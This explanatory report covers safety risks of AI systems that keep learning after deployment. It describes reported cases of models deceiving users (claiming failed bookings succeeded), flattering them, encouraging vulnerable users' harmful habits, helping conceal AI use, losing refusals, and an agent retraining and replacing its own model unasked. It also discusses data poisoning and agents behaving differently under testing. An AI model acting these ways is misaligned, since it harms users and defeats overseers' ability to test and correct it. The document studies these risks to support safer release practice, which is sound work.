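Some systems also determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether a defendant detained before trial would have committed another crime or failed to appear. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

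A Bayesian learner that ignores this selection can become confidently wrong. Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 database scripts. Reviewers run the 200 that look most likely to work, and 180 of them do. Only 320 of the other 800 would have worked, so the true success rate is 50%. If the agent starts with a uniform prior and treats the 200 results as a random sample, its posterior has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which leaves almost no probability near 50%.

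The correct likelihood includes the probability of observing the outcome at all. If y is the outcome and o = 1 means that somebody observed it, then

$$P(y,\,o=1\mid\theta)=P(y\mid\theta)\,P(o=1\mid y,\theta)$$

The last factor does not affect the posterior if the selection depends only on information the learner already has. This was true of the greedy controller, which chose its actions based on its own recorded results. It is not true of the scripts, because the reviewers judged code quality, which also affects whether a script works.

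A model can also draw false conclusions about cases it never observes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example, restated here in terms of loans. One group makes up 90% of applicants and another makes up 10%, and everyone would repay. The lender's model has a single adjustable number. Increasing it raises the predicted chance of repayment for the small group and lowers it equally for the large one. The lender accepts only the small group and sees that all of them repay, so training pushes the number to the top of its permitted range. If that range is wide, the model becomes almost certain that the other 90% of applicants would default.

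*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a system that sends one officer to one of two areas each day. The probability of visiting an area is proportional to the number of crimes on record there, and the officer records crimes only in the area visited. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, the system eventually sends almost every patrol to B, whereas A would get 48% of patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the final allocation is random, with a distribution that depends on the initial records.

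Reports from residents weaken this loop because they arrive regardless of where the officer is. When residents report crimes at the true rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives A a share of the patrols that settles at 46% if the system weights these reports and the officer's discoveries equally, and at 29% if reports have only 5% of the weight.

### Random checks and worst-case estimates

The most direct remedy is to observe some of the missing outcomes. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The software can make a small share of its choices at random, or it can audit a fixed share of the rejected cases, regardless of their scores. Both methods give each case a known probability of being observed, so the software can weight each result by the inverse of that probability.

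Suppose the reviewers of the database scripts also run a random 5% of the 800 they rejected. They run 40 scripts, of which about 16 work. Each audited script represents 20 rejected scripts, so the agent estimates that 320 of the rejected scripts would have worked. Adding the 180 known successes gives the correct rate of 50%. This estimate is right on average, though its standard deviation of about 6 percentage points makes it less precise than the misleading one.

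Audits are expensive when they involve bad loans and unacceptable when they would put people at risk. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies a setting in which doctors must predict patients' chances of recovery, but treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery is observed. For patients whose recovery isn't observed, it evaluates the model against experts' guesses about what would have happened. These guesses are imperfect, but leaving those patients out can bias the evaluation.

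Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume that each rejected applicant's chance of repaying lies within a known interval, and train the model for the worst case in that interval. They prove a limit on how far this model can differ from one trained on complete data. In a lending simulation, the two performed almost equally well. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a separate predictor to fill in unseen outcomes and allows for its errors. In three partly simulated environments, this method did about as well as a system given every outcome. Ensign and colleagues reweighted the crime data before it reached the policing software, which stopped the runaway loop and let the system learn the true rates.

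All this evidence comes from theory and simulations. In real use, the worst-case method needs an interval that contains the true value, and data from accepted applicants alone cannot confirm that it does.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "performative" for predictions that influence the outcome they predict. Such predictions can also make themselves less accurate, as when drivers avoid a road because it is forecast to be busy.

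The usual response to changing data is to retrain on the latest data, but retraining also changes the predictions, and therefore the next data. Suppose a video service predicts how many minutes a day someone will spend on a certain kind of video, and promotes that kind of video in proportion to the prediction. The person watches for 10 minutes, plus e minutes for every minute predicted. Each new estimate is then

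$$\theta_{t+1}=10+e\,\theta_t$$

If e is 0.5 and the first estimate is 0, the next four estimates are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and later ones settle at 20. If e is 1.1, the next four are 10, 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and the estimates keep growing until something outside the equation stops them, such as the length of the day. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable value by e, so the estimates settle only if e is below 1.

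Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The minimum curvature of the loss is γ, and the larger it is, the less the best-fitting parameters move when the data change. The slope of the loss can change only so quickly as the data or the parameters change, and β is that limit. For squared error in the video example, γ equals β and ε equals e, so the condition is again that e is below 1.

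Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any of these assumptions does not hold. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise notes that there is then no guarantee. Neural networks generally don't meet the curvature requirement, because many different settings of their weights work equally well. Retraining may still settle in practice, but this theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

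A stable model can still be a bad one. When the video service settles at 20 minutes, its predictions are accurate, so checking their accuracy would reveal no problem, even though the service's promotion causes half of the viewing. If the model's influence on the data is weak enough, the stable point is close to the point with the lowest loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case with stronger influence where the only stable point has the highest loss of any point.

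*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when each new model is trained on data from several earlier rounds, not just the latest. This method also converged faster in the paper's tests.

The formula above shows when older data help. If e is −1.2, as it might be for a traffic forecast that drivers react against, training on only the latest data makes the estimates swing ever more widely around the stable value. Training equally on the last two rounds makes the swings die out, because the two rounds' errors partly cancel. If e is 1.1, the estimates move away from the stable value without limit even when both rounds are used, because both are wrong in the same direction.

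### Incentives to make users more predictable

Another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a learner can lower its error by influencing people. Suppose the probability that someone clicks on an article is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the system's prediction exceeds 50%. Retraining settles at a prediction of 75%, which matches the true probability. But the average squared error is lowest at a prediction of 83%, when the true probability is only 77%. The exaggerated prediction makes the person more likely to click and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

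A learner that considers only its next prediction has no reason to exaggerate, because the benefit comes later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated when learning algorithms begin to pursue such delayed benefits. In one test, a learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the intended answer was zero for both. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero on the next turn, so a slightly worse prediction now made the next turn easier.

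Ordinary training gave the intended answer. Population-based training runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Adding it sometimes produced learners that used the trick, because the selection rewarded results over many turns. In a simulated news recommender, the same method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The simulation was built to allow drift, so the experiment shows only that this kind of selection can increase it. A company makes a similar selection when it runs several versions of a recommender for weeks and keeps the one with the best engagement, even if each version learns only from immediate clicks.

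Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

There is also evidence that recommenders change real users. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 4,965 people in the United States completed about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved answers on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. It also raised the share who followed at least one conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. There was no significant effect on which party people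 supported or on hostility between supporters of different parties.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. This may help explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment suggests that restoring an old checkpoint will not necessarily restore users' earlier views and habits, so the restored system may learn from people whom the newer version has changed. The experiment does not show that X's algorithm had learned to change opinions or benefited from doing so.

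### Training on users' approval

A controller rewarded by people's ratings can increase its reward by influencing those people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave positive or negative feedback. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model to produce more of the answers that the simulated users liked and fewer of those they disliked, then repeated the process with the new version.

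The experiment used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and others asked whether to try something risky for the first time. A third group asked political questions. The rest wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and they could not see its output.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted it to. In the booking task, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users gave poor ratings when it mentioned an error. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion weights showed the same general pattern.

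In these first tests, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then ran the harmful-habit setting with a population in which only some users did so. The text describing those users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The majority's sensible ratings therefore did not protect the minority. A random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two with vulnerable users. The model also did not differ from the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

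The researchers tested two remedies. The first added examples from safety training to every round. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model replaced its lies with something the filter was much less likely to catch. It tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

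The models are now old, and Williams and colleagues deliberately chose situations where they expected problems. They also call the simulated feedback on risky actions unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show what training on approval can produce, but not how often it does so with real users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder form of the problem reached the public about five months later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

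OpenAI's update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

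OpenAI released the update after automated evaluations generally looked good and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results. The A/B test used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had just become a training reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please raters.

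The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Live use revealed within days what the tests had missed, which partly supports Jackson and colleagues' argument that real users expose faults quickly. But a system on Cursor's five-hour cycle could release about 19 more versions between that Thursday and Monday.

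OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, and in some cases to add an early trial with volunteers. In its account, OpenAI does not report how well these measures worked. It also calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed to the problem is uncertain.

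### An agent that learned to hide signs of AI

Feedback that accurately represents a user's wishes can also train a controller to act against someone else. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains a personal agent while people use it. After each of the agent's replies, a judge model reads the user's next message and scores the reply as good, bad or neutral. If the message contains a useful correction, the judge turns it into a short hint. The software calculates how seeing the hint in advance would have changed the agent's word choices, and adjusts the agent's weights in that direction.

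In one test, a simulated student used the agent for mathematics homework while trying not to appear to rely on AI. The student asked for a revision whenever an answer contained typical signs of AI writing, such as bold text, numbered lists or a boxed final answer. The student's first message in each session did not mention this preference, so an acceptable first reply meant that the agent had learned it earlier. When the agent learned from the student alone, it took an average of 19.2 sessions over five trials to give an acceptable first reply three times in a row.

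The average fell to 11.6 when the same model also learned from a simulated teaching assistant, who marked the homework, and a simulated teacher, who commented on it. So the same weights served both the student who wanted to hide the use of AI and the people who assessed the work. The teaching assistant rewarded detailed marking and the teacher rewarded friendly comments, but neither gave feedback on the concealment.

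Wang and colleagues present this as successful personalisation. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the test as an example of poor incentives. The essay compares agents that learn on the job to people whose pay depends on billable hours or sales, who may become less honest or more manipulative over time. The test is weak evidence for that broader concern, because the agent only learned to avoid certain formatting, and the test did not measure whether it became more deceptive in other tasks.

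It does identify a limit of learning from users. Cursor's engineers noticed and corrected Composer's reward hacks, some of which had frustrated users, but the student has no reason to complain when concealment succeeds. To prevent concealment, an operator would need a rule or a source of feedback that does not depend on the student's satisfaction. Wang and colleagues did not test such a safeguard.

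### Deliberately false feedback

Some people may deliberately give misleading ratings to make a system behave badly, which is known as data poisoning. Williams and colleagues list this as one reason user feedback is unreliable. Everyone whose ratings enter the training data has some influence over the next version, and that influence is likely to be greatest on subjects few other people rate.

Continual learning can make poisoning harder to detect. When a customer submits a dataset for fine-tuning, the developer can check all of it for suspicious patterns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could instead give harmful examples to a continually learning agent one at a time, and each might look harmless by itself.

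The robust filters described earlier offer only partial protection. WoLF limits the influence of a single surprising observation, but many ratings that agree can look like a real change in what users want. A Bayesian learner that treats these ratings as independent will become more confident with each one, even if they all come from the same person. It could count ratings that may share a source as one piece of evidence, but it would then learn more slowly when many honest users agree.

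Williams and colleagues did not test defences against deliberate attackers, and their filter for harmful conversations was unreliable even without any.

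## Unintended changes in behaviour and safety tests that go out of date

Even an update based on accurate, harmless data can do damage by changing behaviour that nobody meant to change, such as a language model's refusal of dangerous requests. The risk is greatest when nobody reviews the change before it takes effect. Over many updates, small changes can add up to drift, a gradual movement away from the behaviour of the version that engineers tested.

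### How an update to one behaviour changes another

A language model can lose its refusals through catastrophic forgetting, because they share weights with its skills. Let L_new be the loss on a new task, and let L_safe measure how badly the network handles requests it should refuse. A training step of size η changes the second loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

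The step has almost no effect on refusals if the two gradients are at right angles, but it makes refusals worse if they point in broadly opposite directions. Ordinary training on the new task never calculates the safety gradient, so it can't avoid steps that make refusals worse.

A hypothetical network has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, which both start at 1. It refuses a harmful request if θ₁ + θ₂ is above zero, and its answers get shorter as θ₂ − 2θ₁ rises. Each step of training for shorter answers lowers θ₁ by 0.2 and raises θ₂ by 0.1, which raises θ₂ − 2θ₁ by 0.5 but lowers θ₁ + θ₂ by 0.1. After 19 steps the network still refuses, so a test that only counts refusals would show no change. It stops refusing at the 20th step, when θ₁ + θ₂ reaches zero.

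*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern that other researchers reported in real language models in 2024. The models stay safe after small changes to their weights, but their safety collapses abruptly once the changes pass a certain size.

### Harmless data that weakens safety training

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples could compromise a language model's safety training. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets could unintentionally weaken it. Bach and colleagues measured how the damage develops when a model learns several harmless tasks in turn.

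In one study, researchers trained three small language models in four stages, on general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and then reading comprehension. After each stage, they sent the model a standard set of harmful requests and recorded the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that produced a harmful answer. Before this training, the rate was 2.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. With ordinary training, the rates averaged 36.7% and 44.2%, respectively, over the four stages.

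Bach and colleagues suspected that some training examples do much more damage than others. They measured each example's gradient, which shows how strongly training on it would change the weights. The largest gradients often came from short-answer tasks, where the model's usual long reply was far from the one-word target. In a preliminary experiment with only the general instructions, they trained Qwen2.5 on a fifth of the examples. The attack success rate rose to 18.4% with the largest-gradient examples, but only to 5.8% with those whose gradients were closest to the median.

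Their method applies this selection to every batch of training data. It first discards examples with an unusually high or low loss, then measures the gradients of the rest and trains on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median. The table gives the average attack success rate over the four stages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
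| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Examples with gradients near the median | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Examples with the smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safest but reduced performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points compared with choosing those near the median. On Llama, random selection achieved nearly half of the improvement, so selecting by gradient size explains only the rest. Elastic weight consolidation helped little on that model, which fits the weakness described earlier that importance penalties protect only what the old data exercised.

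Bach and colleagues think the damaging examples pull a model back towards its state before safety training, when it had only learned to predict text. Models trained on the largest gradients ended up closer to that earlier state. Limiting the size of each gradient hardly helped (the rate on Qwen2.5 was 31.2%), which suggests that the content of these examples matters as well as their strength. But the direct evidence about the direction of the pull is weak, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk updated in February 2026, Chan describes an extreme case in which training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a small collection of web text turned it back into something like a base model, which only continues the text it receives.

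The improvement from selecting examples requires 51% more computation. The rates varied widely between stages, and no model had more than 8 billion weights. The experiment shows that harmless updates can erode refusals, but because the datasets were fixed in advance, it does not show how quickly live feedback would do so.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also have broad effects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported that fine-tuning language models on insecure code led to misaligned behaviour in other areas, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, and called this emergent misalignment. They chose the insecure examples deliberately. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with agents that deteriorate while learning from their own work, without anyone selecting harmful data.

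A deployed coding agent that is rewarded when programmers accept its code could accidentally train on insecure code, because programmers sometimes accept code with security flaws they haven't noticed. The experiments on emergent misalignment used deliberately chosen examples, so they don't show whether a realistic mixture of good and flawed code would cause it.

### Agents that get worse as they learn

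Shao and colleagues tested agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. In the tests of weight changes, language models that trained on problems they had generated themselves all scored lower on safety tests afterwards, although the problems contained no explicitly harmful material. The researchers tested two models every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually. An agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites at first, but did neither after training itself on increasingly difficult tasks.

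An agent's memory can make it less safe even when its weights are frozen. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of programming problems three times and wrote down the strategies that had helped. Adding these strategies to its input reduced its refusal rate for malicious code requests from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of customer service, the agent's rate of unsafe responses was stable until about the 60th round and then rose sharply. According to the logs, the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. In effect, it had learned with a very high gain, since one rating outweighed more than 50 rounds of experience.

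A workflow can become less safe without any change to the model or its memory. Shao and colleagues used a program to optimise an agent's workflow for ordinary coding problems. The original workflow generated one answer, while the optimised one generated three and combined them. The refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured detailed answers, which gave working malware an advantage over harmless imitations with less detail.

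The results for tools are weaker evidence of deterioration. When agents wrote a tool and then reused it in a riskier situation, an average of 65.5% of test cases across eight models ended in an unsafe action. This shows poor security practice, but the experiment did not establish that the agents became less secure as they gained experience.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories, repeating each test five times. This comparison helps to separate the effect of having memories from the effect of their content. Neutral memories did little harm, but biased ones made every model noticeably worse at using its tools. Each memory stated the personal context it came from, so the models had enough information to recognise that it didn't apply. The problem persisted when ordinary memory software selected what to store and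 retrieve, and when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories were biased.

An agent's memory can become biased without a bad experience or an attacker. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. An agent that repeatedly summarises its own notes might shorten this to "likes spicy food", then strengthen it to "loves very spicy food", and finally recommend something the user can't eat. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε and the errors accumulate, the total after T rewrites can reach Tε. Comparing the notes with the original conversation every N rewrites would keep the total to about Nε. This argument is theoretical, and Lam and colleagues leave testing it to future work.

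Estimates of how long an agent can run before it drifts are much less reliable than these experiments. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, but this comes from a simulation whose designers chose the rules for how agents deteriorate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of about 1,000 interactions and credits it to Lam and colleagues, but their paper contains neither a simulation nor that number. Neither figure is a sound basis for deciding how often to test an agent.

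An agent can also start an update that nobody requested. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported controlled experiments in which a coding agent was asked only to fix an application's wrong answers. The agent retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and the agent.

### Drift between separate releases

Behaviour also changes when developers follow the conventional cycle of training, testing and releasing a new version. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared four models that accept both text and images with their successors. A team of 26 specialists wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, designed to produce harmful answers. All eight models received the same prompts. Raters then gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the answers were, without knowing which model had produced each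 one.

Attack success rose for the GPT and Claude models and fell for the Pixtral and Qwen models. The table compares the overall changes that Ford and colleagues report with their rates for each model, averaged here over prompts with and without images.

| Family | Older release | Newer release | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.5% (GPT-4o) | 26.8% (GPT-5) | +8% |
| Claude | Under 3% (Sonnet 3.5) | 19–20% (Sonnet 4.5) | +10% |
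| Pixtral | 67.5% (12B) | 55% (Large) | −7% |
| Qwen | 34% (VL Plus) | 34.5% (Omni) | −5% |

The two sets of figures don't match. Both show that GPT and Claude became more vulnerable and Pixtral became less vulnerable, but the individual rates for Qwen show almost no change. The directions of the changes for GPT, Claude and Pixtral are therefore more trustworthy than the sizes, and the improvement for Qwen is doubtful.

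Seventeen people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. A stricter second panel would have raised the rates for every family, so it can't explain why GPT's rose while Pixtral's fell. The newer GPT and Claude models refused far fewer prompts outright, which is a more likely contributor. In trying to reduce needless refusals, developers may also have lost some necessary ones, but Ford and colleagues saw only the models' answers and could not determine the cause.

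Claude still had the lowest rates in both generations, and newer releases have since replaced the models the study compared. The study covers only single exchanges in English. It shows that a good test result for one version doesn't guarantee a good result for its successor, even when the developer had months to test the new one. It doesn't show that learning after release is worse than releasing separate versions.

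### Why a test result describes only one version

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with the example of a government institute that tests a model and writes a report. The report is useful because users will get the same model that the institute tested. If the model keeps learning from its users, the report soon describes a version that no longer exists.

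The essay imagines a coding assistant that passes its tests and then changes in three ways:

- It learns more about exploiting security flaws from legitimate conversations with security researchers, so the original test of its capabilities becomes too low an estimate.
- It learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and it refuses less often.
- It learns to recognise the style of a formal test and behaves more cautiously there than in ordinary use.

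These scenarios are hypothetical. The second is the closest to existing evidence because Bach and colleagues measured a loss of refusals, although they used fixed datasets rather than users' objections. This scenario also shows how a correct inference can lead to a harmful policy. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose. A system that learns from user satisfaction will correctly conclude that someone who objects probably has a legitimate purpose, and will start to help all 100. The harm done by the other five may be much greater than the inconvenience of refusing the 95.

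Developers could test more often, but Chan points out that current safety tests are too expensive to run continually. On Composer's five-hour cycle, more than 30 new versions would appear during a week-long red-team exercise. Automated tests are quicker but can miss behaviour that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's did with sycophancy.

Frequent testing can also make the tests less informative. Chan warns that a model that learns from the tests, or from feedback based on them, may adapt to the tests themselves. The Oxford essay makes the same prediction. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data, but this is harder if the system learns from everything it encounters.

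After an accident, investigators would have to find out which version of the controller caused it, and whether the fault came from the original training, later learning or both. Without saved checkpoints, they could not rerun that version.

The Oxford essay limits its argument to changes in the weights. It treats memory as a separate and easier problem, because an operator can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Being able to delete documents is a real advantage, but Shao and colleagues' experiments show that tests can go out of date even when the weights are frozen. Their coding agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points solely because of text accumulated in its memory. Testing the underlying model without that memory would have shown only the original refusal rate of 99.4%.

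### Bounded and legible updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* separates two properties, both matters of degree, that affect how serious these problems are. An update method is bounded if there is a limit to how far the agent can move from the checkpoint its developers tested, and unbounded otherwise. Updates are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and opaque otherwise.

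People can read a short instruction file such as CLAUDE.md, and limiting its length helps to bound how much it changes the model's behaviour. Repeatedly training all of a model's weights makes changes that are opaque and, unless engineers add a limit, unbounded. A low-rank add-on falls between the two, because people can't easily read it but engineers can remove it to recover the original model.

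The essay argues that all the risks it describes are much worse when updates are unbounded and opaque. The refund example supports part of this argument. The researchers used the logs to identify the experience that had changed the agent's behaviour, and they could have restored the original agent by deleting the memory, because its weights had not changed. If a similar change had been made in the weights, they would have had to restore an earlier checkpoint and lose everything useful the agent had learned since.

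Neither property guarantees safety. A person can read a strategy such as "give a complete and detailed solution" without realising that it will make the agent refuse less often. A bound on the weights is useful only if engineers know how much change is safe. In the example with two weights, a limit of 19 steps would preserve the refusals but a limit of 20 would not. Real models can also lose their safety abruptly, so engineers would have to test behaviour near the limit as well as at the starting point.

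### How values might change in use

The same essay predicts that continual learning could change an agent's goals and values as well as individual behaviours. It forecasts three ways this could happen.

In the simplest of the three predictions, the developer loses control over what the agent learns from. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward misconduct and add examples of the behaviour it wants. After release, the training material comes from the agent's work, and the agent becomes more like one that scores well at that job. Results on harmless fine-tuning and self-training make this the best supported of the three. But those experiments measured refusals and other behaviour, and a model that refuses fewer requests may have lost a habit without acquiring a new goal.

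The second possibility is value systematisation, Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to treat its separate values as special cases of one simpler, broader value. The essay compares this to a person with ordinary moral intuitions who becomes a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by their effect on total welfare. Such a change can lead to conclusions that many people welcome, such as greater concern for animals, or to ones that almost everyone would find appalling.

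Several situations could prompt an agent to reconsider its values. It may find that being helpful conflicts with being harmless and rank one above the other. It may have to act when nobody has said what they want. Developers may also deliberately encourage reflection, as Anthropic does in the document that sets out Claude's intended values. Any conclusion reached in an ordinary chat disappears when the conversation ends, but an agent with a lasting memory could save it and act on it for months.

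One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The essay argues that planning often involves questioning subgoals, so even an agent built only to be capable will have the habit of questioning goals. It acknowledges that the step from subgoals to the agent's most basic aims is less obvious, and that other researchers disagree. This step is the weakest part of the argument, because a coding agent may often abandon a plan to rewrite a file without ever asking whether it should write code.

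The third possibility, which the essay calls memetic spread, is that values pass from one copy of an agent to others through shared memories or weight updates. Alex Mallen argues that some values would spread more readily than others, because an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to shape what later copies value, while one that only wants to finish its current task does not. This spread would therefore favour the values that developers should worry about most.

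Some chatbot characters have encouraged people to share text that recreates them in other conversations. This is some evidence of indirect spread, because people did the copying, but direct spread between agents remains a prediction. Legible updates could be more dangerous than opaque ones here, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in text files could copy itself by copying the files, without having to steal any weights.

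The essay predicts that all of this will make testing before release less informative. Testers can write an artificial memory as long as a real one, but they can't easily reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of work. Leaving dangerous information out of the original training data could also offer less protection, because an agent might learn it later.

The authors think companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the public, especially if readable memories are good enough for most jobs. They expect open-source versions to appear anyway once the technology is widespread, and competition could then change the companies' decisions. Companies might also keep such agents for their own research and release only tested snapshots. The tests would then cover what the public uses, but not the agents that keep learning inside the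 company.

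## Testing, limiting and reversing updates

A release gate is a set of checks that a new version of a controller must pass before it reaches all users. Gates are hard to run on a controller that updates every few hours, because tests take time and chance affects their results. Operators can make testing easier by limiting how far the controller may move from a tested version, or by confining its learning to a part that people can inspect and delete. They also need records that let them undo an update after release.

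### The stages of a release gate

A gate for a coding agent might have four stages:

1. Software runs the new version on a stored set of tasks, including requests that it should refuse, and compares the results with those of an earlier version.
2. If the results are good enough, the operator sends the new version a small random share of real requests, such as 1%.
3. The operator compares errors, complaints and refusals between the two versions, and increases the share in steps while every measure stays within limits set in advance.
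4. If a measure crosses its limit, the software sends all requests back to the old checkpoint. This is a rollback.

The test suite that Cursor runs in each five-hour cycle belongs to the first stage.

The trial on real requests limits how many people a bad version can affect, but it finds rare faults slowly. If a new version gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, the trial needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one, and someone still has to recognise it. A service with a million conversations a day would take three days to collect that many from 1% of its traffic. On a five-hour cycle, 14 newer versions would be waiting by then.

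A trial can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's did before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI told its testers to focus on tone and style but did not explicitly ask them to look for sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. Where users share a resource, as Lyft's passengers share drivers, the operator needs to run a switchback test instead of testing the update on a random share of traffic.

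### How many test cases a gate needs

A five-hour cycle produces 144 updates in 30 days. Suppose the tested version handles 99% of requests correctly, and the operator wants to notice if a new version handles only 98%. The standard approximation for the number of test cases is

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

with p₀ = 0.99 and p₁ = 0.98. The value 1.645 sets the rate of false alarms at 5% of harmless updates, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of catching a real fall to 98%. The result is about 800 cases. If all 144 updates are harmless, the test still raises about seven false alarms, or one every four days.

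Making false alarms rarer or looking for smaller changes takes more cases:

| Fall to detect | False alarms allowed | Test cases per update |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | 5% of harmless updates | 800 |
| 99% to 98% | 5% chance of even one in 144 updates | 2,100 |
| 99% to 98.9% | 5% of harmless updates | 63,000 |

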